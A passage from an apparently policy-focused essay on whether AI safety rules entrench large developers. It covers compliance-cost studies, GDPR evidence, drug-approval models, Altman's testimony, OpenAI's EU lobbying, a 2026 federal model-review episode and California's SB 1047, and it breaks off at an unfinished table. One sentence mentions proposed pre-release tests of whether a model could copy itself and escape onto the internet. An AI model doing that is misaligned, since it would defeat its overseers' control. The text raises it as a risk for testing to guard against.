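In another invented case, a rule drives out small rivals with combined sales of $100 million a year. One incumbent gains half of those sales and keeps 40 per cent of the money as profit, so P is $20 million. After paying $2 million to comply, it is $18 million better off. If the same law also makes developers liable for disasters, and the incumbent thinks it has a 1 per cent chance each year of paying a $5 billion judgment, L is $50 million and the incumbent is $32 million a year worse off on average. Whether a company wants the law may depend much more on the liability section than on the compliance requirements.

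An exemption also changes P. If every rival in the example has revenue below $500 million, the exemption covers all of them, P is zero, and any cost the law imposes on the incumbent is a net loss. The incumbent might still support the law because it believes in it, fears a stricter one, or wants official approval to reassure its customers, but getting rid of startups would not be its reason.

Incumbents could make much more money from restrictions on open-weight models, because free alternatives hold down prices across the whole market. If those models disappeared and a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could then raise its prices by 1 per cent without losing customers, it would gain $500 million a year, 25 times the $20 million from taking over the small rivals' sales. So it makes sense to examine a safety bill's requirements for open-weight developers more closely than the amount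 of documentation it requires. The gain would be much smaller if foreign developers kept publishing comparable models that customers could still download legally.

Businesses outside the AI industry can meet the condition more easily. The *Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the entrenched groups whose interests AI threatens. A rule against AI giving legal advice would cost law firms nothing to obey, so C and L would both be close to zero for them. Lawyers would resemble Yandle's bootleggers more closely than any AI company does. This applies mainly to rules on particular uses of AI, and much less to safety duties for frontier models.

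### Who pays for ordinary compliance?

In the American economy as a whole, small firms without an exemption don't bear the highest share of compliance costs, contrary to the worked example's prediction. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. It combined the scores with government data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill went on complying with rules. The average was 1.34 per cent on the narrowest definition and 3.33 per cent on the broadest, which includes taxes.

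The compliance burden rises with firm size up to around 500 employees, then falls. As a share of wages, firms of that size spend about 47 per cent more on compliance than the smallest firms and 18 per cent more than the largest. The largest firms therefore spend roughly a quarter more than the smallest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions and lighter requirements for small businesses, and found no evidence that gentler enforcement explained it. Beyond 500 employees, economies of scale reduce the burden because large firms can hand compliance to specialists. JPMorgan Chase, for example, told shareholders in 2014 that it was adding 13,000 employees over three years for regulatory, compliance and control work.

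This is good evidence that governments can shield small firms by writing exemptions, and that mid-sized firms bear part of the cost. It is weaker evidence about whether rules keep new firms out, because the data cover only existing firms and omit founders who read the rules and gave up. Trebbi and colleagues also did not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which may be what stops newcomers. Their main measure is also a poor fit for AI because it counts wages, while frontier developers spend heavily on computing. A rule that made a developer repeat an expensive test would barely change its payroll.

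The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a closer parallel to AI rules because it covers digital products. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, followed more than 27,000 leading websites and recorded which outside companies supplied them with services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15 per cent for visitors in the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and a measure of concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. (This does not mean that the leaders gained 17 percentage points of market share.) Most of the increase was among suppliers that use personal data, and much of it came from companies owned by Facebook and Google.

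*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, found a similar pattern among more than 110,000 websites over 18 months. Concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Even websites aimed at people outside the EU, which the law did not bind, cut their connections to suppliers.

So a rule written to restrain large technology companies seems to have helped some of them at first. But Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. The effect lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Seven months of higher concentration is a real harm, though much smaller than the permanent cartel Andreessen predicts. The results also don't suggest that Google or Facebook wanted the law.

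The concentration came about as websites chose which suppliers to drop, and a nervous customer may well keep the famous one. This mechanism is the part that transfers best to AI, since a hospital that could be sued over a faulty AI system might choose its developer in the same way. Exempting small developers wouldn't prevent this, and could make it worse if customers treated an official safety report as a sign of quality that exempt developers lacked. But the effect could appear more slowly in AI, because a business that has built its software around one model may find it harder to switch than a website that can drop one of a dozen suppliers in an afternoon.

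Researchers disagree much more about GDPR's effect on mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. They reasoned that developers launch an app when they expect it to earn more than it costs to make. GDPR raised that cost and reduced what developers could earn from users' data, so some apps would no longer be worth launching. The researchers found that more than a third of available apps left the store when the law took effect, and that the rate at which new apps entered then fell by 47.2 per cent.

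The number of successful new apps fell nearly as much as entry overall, according to Janßen and colleagues, who counted apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year or so of launch. Developers can't tell in advance which app will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of them also prevents many of the successes. Using an economic model of the market, the researchers estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually cut the benefit to consumers by 32 per cent, without counting any benefit from better privacy.

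A response from researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google caused most of the disappearances itself. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of its software, and it then removed outdated ones on a larger scale than ever before. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store lost about 8 per cent of its apps before the law and another 10 per cent over the following quarters, while Google's lost a third.

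The comparison with Apple's app store is persuasive about the exits because Google's purge did not affect Apple's store. It doesn't show what would have happened without GDPR, which applied to apps in both stores, and Apple probably had fewer neglected apps to lose, because it had always cleared out old ones and charged developers $99 a year. Even so, it is hard to believe that GDPR alone removed a third of the apps in Google's store and had so little effect on Apple's. The Oxford researchers are less certain about the fall in new apps, which they think Google's tougher reviews and changed search results might help explain.

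In October 2019, Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed, and 85 per cent complained of administrative burdens. These are developers' own explanations, and they come only from those who were still in business. They make it likely that GDPR discouraged some apps, but they don't support the figure of a third.

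Apps are a poor model for frontier AI because a single programmer can make one, and a modest legal bill can be enough to stop that programmer. Janßen and colleagues also counted apps without showing that large companies gained from the losses. The study is more relevant to small companies that build products on other companies' models. A frontier rule with a high threshold would exempt them, but a rule that applied to every AI product could cause a similar loss, which would go unnoticed because the missing products would never have been released.

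### When entry needs permission

American airlines are the clearest case of a regulator keeping rivals out. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry, routes and fares. In 1971, Stigler pointed out that there had been no new trunk airline, or major long-distance carrier, for 33 years. Ordinary compliance costs can't explain this, because a company with the money, aircraft and pilots still needed the board's consent.

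Congress ended these controls with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 and later abolished the board. That counts against the idea that a captured rule is permanent, although the controls had lasted 40 years. It also counts against Stigler's claim that elections can't correct the imbalance, because Congress acted even though the established airlines had a lot to lose.

The case applies only partly to AI, because the board's limits on entry were economic and protected airlines from competition, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, was responsible for safety. New airlines entered after 1978 even though they still had to meet safety requirements. The history therefore supports Andreessen's fear of "government-blessed" vendors if an AI licensing office can consider whether the market needs another developer. It supports that fear much less if the office can consider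 only whether a model is safe and must approve any developer that passes.

Even an office of that kind may favour large companies, as Carpenter shows with a mathematical model of drug approval. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve every new prescription drug, and earlier research had found that larger and more experienced companies won approval faster. One study Carpenter cites found that innovation suffered more at small companies than at large ones after Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. Stigler's followers would infer capture from these findings. Carpenter asked what would happen if no company had any political influence.

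In his model, the regulator watches a drug's trials and counts the harm. The harm seen by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random variation with an average of zero, and σ sets how noisy the trials are. The regulator can't see μ directly and has to estimate it from the results as they come in. Approving too early could damage its reputation for protecting the public, and an approval is hard to reverse. Waiting brings more information but angers the patients who want the drug. The regulator therefore approves only when the benefit of approval outweighs both the estimated danger and the value of learning more.

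Familiarity gives established companies an advantage here. If a company has already submitted 20 drugs, the regulator has a fair idea of how safe its products tend to be. The regulator therefore learns less by waiting longer, so it decides sooner. This can help even a company with a worse-than-average safety record, because the regulator is less uncertain about its products.

Companies that reach a market early have another advantage. The regulator in the model responds to pressure from patients, and patients who already have a treatment stop demanding new ones. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them, a second drug that cures 70 per cent would help only 28,000 of the 40,000 who remain. The regulator therefore has less reason to hurry, even though the second drug is better. The later drug can have the advantage instead if it is a huge improvement, or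 if the regulator expects it to arrive very soon. Large firms often enter first because they have more money. They can also bear delay more easily, a third advantage that requires no favouritism.

Carpenter concludes that Stigler was wrong to infer capture from the pattern of winners and losers, but he doesn't claim that the FDA is free of influence. In his model, political clout increases the early entrant's advantage, so capture and innocent causes can operate together. His result also implies that isolating a regulator from politics wouldn't solve the problem, because early entrants would still have the advantage of familiarity.

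An AI licensing office would probably give familiar companies the same advantage. A handful of leading developers would submit new models every few months, so officials would get to know their staff, methods and usual mistakes, but would know little about a newcomer. The effect could be stronger than with drugs, because tests for dangerous AI capabilities measure harm less directly than clinical trials in patients do, and regulators rely more on their prior opinion of a company when the evidence about its product is noisy. The early entrant's advantage should matter less in AI. Carpenter finds that it shrinks when new products arrive quickly, and AI may have no equivalent of cured patients who stop asking for something better.

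All this applies to rules that require approval. Under a law that requires developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, developers don't wait for officials to approve anything, so familiarity can't get them approved faster.

Carpenter also offers a way to distinguish familiarity from capture once a regulator has a record. If familiarity is the cause, large firms' advantage should shrink or disappear when researchers compare companies with the same number of past submissions. For AI, researchers could compare how long officials take to review a rich company's first model and a startup's first. If the rich company still gets its answer sooner, and its application was no better, political influence becomes a more plausible explanation.

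## What became of the proposals to license AI developers?

The accelerationist objection fits licensing best, because a developer that can't get a licence can't compete at all, however cheap the paperwork. In May 2023 the head of a leading AI company publicly asked for licensing. Congress has never passed a licensing law for AI. By the summer of 2026, though, the American government was influencing when some frontier models could reach the public, and it had held back Anthropic and OpenAI.

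### Altman's request

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by experts independent of the company and the agency. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who might do it.

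An agency staffed from OpenAI's list would support claims of capture, but Altman was answering a question, and much of what he said about the agency's reach weakens those claims. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned that a new agency could impose a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said that training compute would be the easiest measure but that he preferred capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He said startups, independent researchers and open-source developers below the line could proceed under a different framework. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were not for "what these models are capable of today" but for the approach of artificial general intelligence,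 meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people can.

Because this exemption is based on capability, it stops protecting small developers once they catch up. An open-weight model as good as OpenAI's best would need a licence too, and an incumbent would benefit most from the disappearance of such models. Altman said that smaller developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also cause great harm. Someone who cared only about biological weapons would set the same threshold, since a model's danger doesn't depend on who made it. We therefore can't infer the motive for the proposal from its wording.

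Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI. That weakens the simplest version of the bootlegger argument, in which he supported licensing for personal profit, though a chief executive without shares still wants his company to succeed against its competitors.

People at the hearing had already considered the risk of regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, supported an agency and a safety review like the one for new drugs, but he also warned of rules that look like action but "just keep out the little players". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried about rules that help "the big guys to get bigger" and said companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. The large companies also disagreed with each other. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency and asked Congress to regulate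 particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones.

### The plans on paper

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* set out how licensing might work. Of its 24 authors, four listed an affiliation with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The two corresponding authors came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution, both research organisations, and the paper includes a note that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. Still, accelerationists can fairly say that employees of the leading AI companies helped draft the plan for licensing those companies.

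*Frontier AI Regulation* presents licensing as the most preventive of several ways to enforce safety standards, which also include voluntary certification and fines. It recommends licences only for the riskiest activities, and only where other approaches look inadequate. It warns that requiring licences for 2023 models could impose burdens disproportionate to the risk.

A licence could apply at either of two stages. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, with the developer having to show that it has met the safety standards before it releases a model widely. A development licence would be required before training. The argument for licensing this early is that thieves might steal a model before release, or the developer might use it heavily inside the company without ever releasing it. To get a development licence, a developer might have to show that it could protect the model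 from theft and had assessed the risks of the training run.

The development licence is more worrying for competition than the deployment licence. A startup that needs permission to train has only a plan to show investors and officials, while one that needs permission to deploy has a finished model. Officials have to judge the plan mostly by the people behind it, which would increase the advantage that Carpenter's model gives to familiar applicants.

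The paper names capture, concentrated market power and abuse by governments among the risks of its own proposals. Its suggested protections include subsidies to help smaller developers comply, waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated, and powers to act against abuses of market dominance. These are sensible, but a legislature could easily pass the licence and leave out the protections. The paper also suggests that developers hold off on publishing a model's parameters until doing so appears safe enough. (Jeremy Howard, who attacked the licensing proposals that same month, appears among the people thanked for their feedback.)

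The next plan came from the Senate, where Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). The outline published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing their data and reporting incidents. The body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture and the revolving door between regulators and industry.

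Unlike Altman, the senators wanted to license models of GPT-4's generation, which were already on sale. They also wanted to let people sue AI companies for harm, and liability can easily cost an incumbent more than it gains from weaker competition. But their outline had no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies or open models. In that respect it would have been a higher barrier than Altman's version, and legislators could have created it without any company asking them to.

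The framework had sincere supporters. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy backed both licences for models like GPT-4 and legal liability. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who also supported safety rules, conceded in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* in 2024 that licensing "could maybe advantage established players", whereas no company wants more liability.

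Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. Congress has not enacted one. A later bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also require approval before release.

### A different message in Brussels

Before Altman asked the Senate for licences, OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter rules. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that *Time* obtained from the European Commission under freedom of information rules. *Time* published the story in June 2023, a month after the testimony, but most of the lobbying took place in 2022.

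The dispute was over the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials and said they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In a seven-page paper sent to officials that September, the company argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not itself high-risk, even though customers might put it to high-risk uses. It opposed an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also asked officials to exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, and to allow updates to a system for safety reasons without a lengthy official assessment first.

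OpenAI got much of this. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out both the amendment and earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It set a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material, for "foundation models", which are large models trained on broad data. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

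By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is better evidence than exists for most allegations about AI, because the documents show what the company wanted and what it did to get it. They don't show how much difference its efforts made. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, and Parliament had its own reasons to rewrite a draft that predated ChatGPT. It is also unclear whether the public lost, since a law that treated every use of a general-purpose model as high-risk would have imposed heavy duties on plenty of harmless work.

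The lobbying was for weaker rules, but it could still have hurt small companies. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a risky purpose. That is often a smaller company than the one that built the model, so a model developer might lighten its own burden by shifting some of it to its customers.

Altman's testimony doesn't strictly contradict any of this, because he wanted licences for powerful future systems, and the European dispute was about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. OpenAI's paper described the company's safety practices at length and called its approach "industry-leading". But Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that the company refused when politicians proposed to make such practices a legal minimum.

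### Altman turns against approval

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about beating China in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators America must not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. Lima-Strong (2025) wrote in *Transcript* that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". Asked about letting the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards for AI, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

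By June 2026, Sam Altman was urging Congress to reject any law that would make developers get federal permission before a launch, according to people familiar with his message cited in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He asked instead for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, and for more government scientists who understand cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. By July he had also published a plan for an international forum that would certify companies, so he still supported some official standards but objected to giving the government a veto over releases.

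Entrenching capture could explain why OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, but it does not easily explain why the company later dropped the idea. If OpenAI had wanted licences as a defence against competition, it had more reason to want them in 2025, when its rivals included cheap open-weight models from China. It might have given up after seeing that Congress would pair licensing with exposure to lawsuits, or that the new administration had no interest. In that case, the 2023 request could still have been an attempt at capture, but no licensing law passed, so no rival lost anything by it.

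OpenAI looks much more like a company trying to weaken regulation than one using it for protection from competitors, if we judge it by the details it fought over, as Yandle would have advised. In 2022, 2025 and 2026, it opposed binding duties that officials or legislators were considering. The agency Altman described in May 2023 didn't exist, and it was for models that nobody had built, so supporting it required little of him.

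Altman may also have changed his mind, but his own argument for licences grows stronger as models improve, and models in 2026 were far more capable than GPT-4. He would need to have learned something that outweighed this, for example that testing works well without a veto. Fear of falling behind China can't be the whole explanation, because he had already listed it as a danger of regulation in 2023. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi's commentary on the 2025 hearing, includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood. That is probably the simplest explanation, and it applies equally well to 2023, when the mood favoured regulation.

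His request for more government testing doesn't fully fit any of these accounts. A company seeking weak oversight shouldn't want a well-funded testing office, because such an office would depend less on what companies tell it. But taxpayers would pay for the tests, and OpenAI could release its models whatever the results.

### Approval without a licensing law

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The process was voluntary, and the order explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release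 of GPT-5.6.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged from these events that the government was now licensing models in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). A developer may be free to refuse a request, but it will think hard about refusing an official who recently took a competitor's best products off the market.

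In one way this was worse than a licensing law. A statute would normally say which models need approval, what a developer must prove, how long officials may take and where the developer can appeal. But the administration would not disclose details of its system, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Opponents of licensing had kept a formal regime out of federal law, but the government got much of the same power from a law written for another purpose.

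The events of June count against the simplest form of the capture objection. The licences Stigler described protected established firms from newcomers, but these restrictions cost two of the leading labs sales while startups and open-weight developers carried on. If Anthropic supported regulation to protect itself from competitors, the restrictions worked against that aim, because it lost its best products for 19 days while any rival with a comparable model could pursue its customers.

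The 30-day review is harder to judge. If a lab is three months ahead of its rivals and has to hold back a finished model for a month while they release theirs freely, it loses a third of its lead. If every rival has to wait a month too, it keeps its full lead. The review may not delay the release if the lab hands over the model while still running its own final tests. A voluntary review of the top models therefore hurts the leaders most when developers just behind them don't take part.

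The leading labs could still benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI now know which officials to call and what worries those officials, and a newcomer with its first frontier model won't. Such familiarity helped early applicants in Carpenter's model. The labs might also come to like the rules once they have paid to comply, as large firms did with the cotton-dust limits. A few months is too short to see either effect.

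### Control by the government of the day

The episode also shows a danger that capture theory doesn't cover well. People in power, rather than the industry, may use the regulator for their own ends, applying a safety rule to punish a company they dislike or reward one they favour. *Frontier AI Regulation* had warned in 2023 that "narrow political interests" might abuse the power to restrict frontier models.

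The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department division that assesses the safety of new models, is poorly placed to resist pressure. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former government officials anonymously told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

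The centre was already weak. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, Congress began asking why it has stopped publishing its research.

ABC News reports that critics fear the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or alter and mute its findings to please the technology industry. The second fear is of ordinary regulatory capture, in which industry weakens oversight, in this case through the White House. The same arrangement could therefore harm one AI company and protect another. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it plainly needs.

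None of this proves that the action against Anthropic was political. David Sacks's accusation against the company the year before suggests a possible motive for the administration, but a motive isn't proof, just as it isn't when accelerationists accuse the companies. Anthropic's two models may have posed a danger that other models didn't. To find out, outsiders would need to compare the test results and see whether officials treated equally capable models from different companies alike. They can't do that while the centre publishes nothing.

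The accelerationists are partly right about regulatory capture. When officials can stop a release without explaining themselves, every developer has a reason to seek their favour, and the richest companies are best able to do so. Political control can then turn into the government-approved cartel that Andreessen predicted. But the remedy might be a law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, which would mean more written regulation than exists now.

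Such a law would also have to settle who runs the regulator. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September 2026 for a cabinet-level AI agency. An agency of that rank could have far more money and expertise than the Commerce Department's small centre, and so depend less on the companies. But presidents choose the heads of cabinet departments and can dismiss them at will, which would leave decisions about AI models open to White House influence. Blumenthal and Hawley's independent body would reduce that influence, but independence offers less protection against the industry itself. The Civil Aeronautics Board was also an independent agency, and it protected existing airlines by shutting out new ones for so long.

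## What did the fight over California's SB 1047 show?

Unlike the federal licensing plans, California's SB 1047 came close enough to becoming law for companies to fight over its details. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Most of the leading AI developers took a public position on it, and Anthropic listed the amendments it wanted. That makes the bill a better test of the capture argument than Altman's testimony, which committed OpenAI to very little.

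### What the bill required

SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them if they didn't. It was not a licensing law, because developers would not have needed permission to train or release a model, as Wiener stressed in a July letter to two investment firms, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

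The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations of computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, produced a new covered model if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. According to Wiener, no model on public release in July 2024 had used 10²⁶ operations.

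Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; or something comparably grave. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count. The developer could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged this first, and a court might have reviewed that judgement later.

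Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let employees take concerns to the state. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, those limits are $10 million and $30 million. Damages after a catastrophe could be far larger.

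The bill required a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance. One seat was for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but work on it would start only if the legislature funded it.

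### What changed in August

The harsher version that opponents attacked that summer would have created a regulator called the Frontier Model Division and made company officers certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped both provisions in mid-August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* explains that the board survived. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

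The change to enforcement was probably the most valuable to the large companies. Under the earlier text, Lovely reports, the attorney general could seek penalties from a developer that ignored the safety rules even if its model had hurt nobody. The amended bill required actual harm or an imminent risk. (In July, Wiener had assured the investors that the state could sue only after a catastrophe. On Lovely's account that wasn't yet true of his own bill, so the investors had some reason to distrust his summary.)

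Wiener also added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to protect startups that adapt open models. It would have made little difference at first. At the 2024 price of about $155 million for 10²⁶ operations, fine-tuning at the compute threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $46 million, well above the minimum. At the $31 million price projected for 2029, the same fine-tuning would cost about $9 million, and the law would not cover it. The minimum would therefore protect startups if prices fell or if a future regulator set the compute threshold too low.

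### The opponents' case

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the accusation of capture most bluntly in *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024). It predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry" and saw "the hidden hand of Big Tech" behind many of the AI bills then before state legislatures. It objected to reporting duties on developers "with meager resources", but did not explain how such a developer would pay for a $100 million training run. It also did not name a company that had helped to write SB 1047.

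Andreessen Horowitz (2024) tried to fill the first of these gaps in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It argued that $100 million was not a high bar because many AI startups, including several it had invested in, had raised well over that amount to train models. But the bill counted the computing cost of training one model, not the money a company had raised. A startup with $150 million would have had to spend two-thirds of it on a single training run to be covered. Some might do that, and the firm was right that they would have little left for lawyers while their largest rivals had "armies" of them. These startups are also the well-funded challengers that an incumbent has most reason to fear, but they are a small part of what people usually mean by startups.

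The letter also warned that the thresholds would soon cover many more companies. It said at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But it wrongly compared the computing used to build those models with a threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. To reach that threshold, a startup would have had to use nearly as much computing to adapt someone else's model as Meta used to build Llama.

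The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised an open letter signed by more than 140 companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter said that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of the complaint. It argued that officers would have to swear to judgements about unlikely disasters, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could imagine, which would make the certificates useless. Wiener removed the perjury penalty, which met most of that objection.

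The opponents' best argument is that SB 1047 could have hurt startups that would never have come near its thresholds and so would have had no duties under it. Many of these startups build on open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to modify. Before publishing a covered model, a company such as Meta would have had to consider what other people might turn it into, and users can strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model. If Meta's lawyers had thought the risk too great, Meta might have stopped publishing its best models. The startups would then have had to rent models from OpenAI or Google.

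The exemption for small-scale fine-tuning would not have solved this problem, because it left the original developer responsible. A programmer who spent $50,000 adapting a covered model from Meta would have had no duties under the bill, but Meta would still have had to test beforehand whether such modifications could make the model dangerous. A company that gives a model away also earns nothing directly from each new user, so even a small legal risk might lead it to stop.

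Fei-Fei Li (2024), a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case in a Fortune op-ed. She argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that a compulsory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open models that someone might later delete. She added that the bill would cover universities if governments ever gave them enough computing to train large models. Her first objection overstates the duty, which was to take reasonable care against a short list of catastrophes. Her kill switch objection was reasonable when she wrote, because the earlier wording limited the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls only for modified versions, as Andreessen Horowitz had noticed. The final text applied that limit to all models.

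Ng also objected, telling Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but this wasn't one of them. Opposition also came from beyond investors and their allies. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that develop or distribute open software and models, told Wiener that they supported responsible development but that his bill would harm the open-source community unless it was changed. After the August amendments, Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that Wiener had appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and done little for universities and open-source developers.

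### The sponsors' answer

Wiener answered that startups were exempt and that the large labs had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing. He had added the $100 million minimum because startups were worried about the compute threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) relays his argument that the bill would reduce the risks of open models at their source without burdening the people who build on those models.

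This deals well with the direct costs to small companies but only partly with the possible loss of their suppliers. How much they would lose depends on premise 5, the claim that the risks don't justify the rules. If Meta's next model gave a would-be terrorist no information beyond what a library has, Meta could test it, record that finding and release the model. It would have to pay for the testing and accept some legal uncertainty. If the model could help someone kill thousands of people, and anyone could remove its safeguards, the bill would probably have kept it off the internet while a closed rival sold an equally capable model under supervision. The rival would have gained a real advantage, but preventing such a release was also the purpose of the law.

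The two sides also disagreed about whether the liability was new. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that American negligence law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products don't harm others. In their view, SB 1047 mostly spelled out what that care involved, although it gave the state more power to act. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. That is a fair point about a customer whose software fails, but the victims of a biological attack would have signed no contract with the developer. Because the duty of care already existed, Meta faced some legal risk when it published a model, and the bill would have affected open release only through any risk it added.

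### Who supported the bill?

Because SB 1047 exempted nearly all startups, any profit that covered an incumbent's compliance and liability costs would have had to come mostly from a shortage of open-weight models. So if the bill was a capture scheme, companies that sold closed models should have supported it, while Meta and startup investors should have opposed it. If it was mainly a burden on the companies it covered, those companies should have opposed it or tried to weaken it.

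| | If the bill protected sellers of closed models | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
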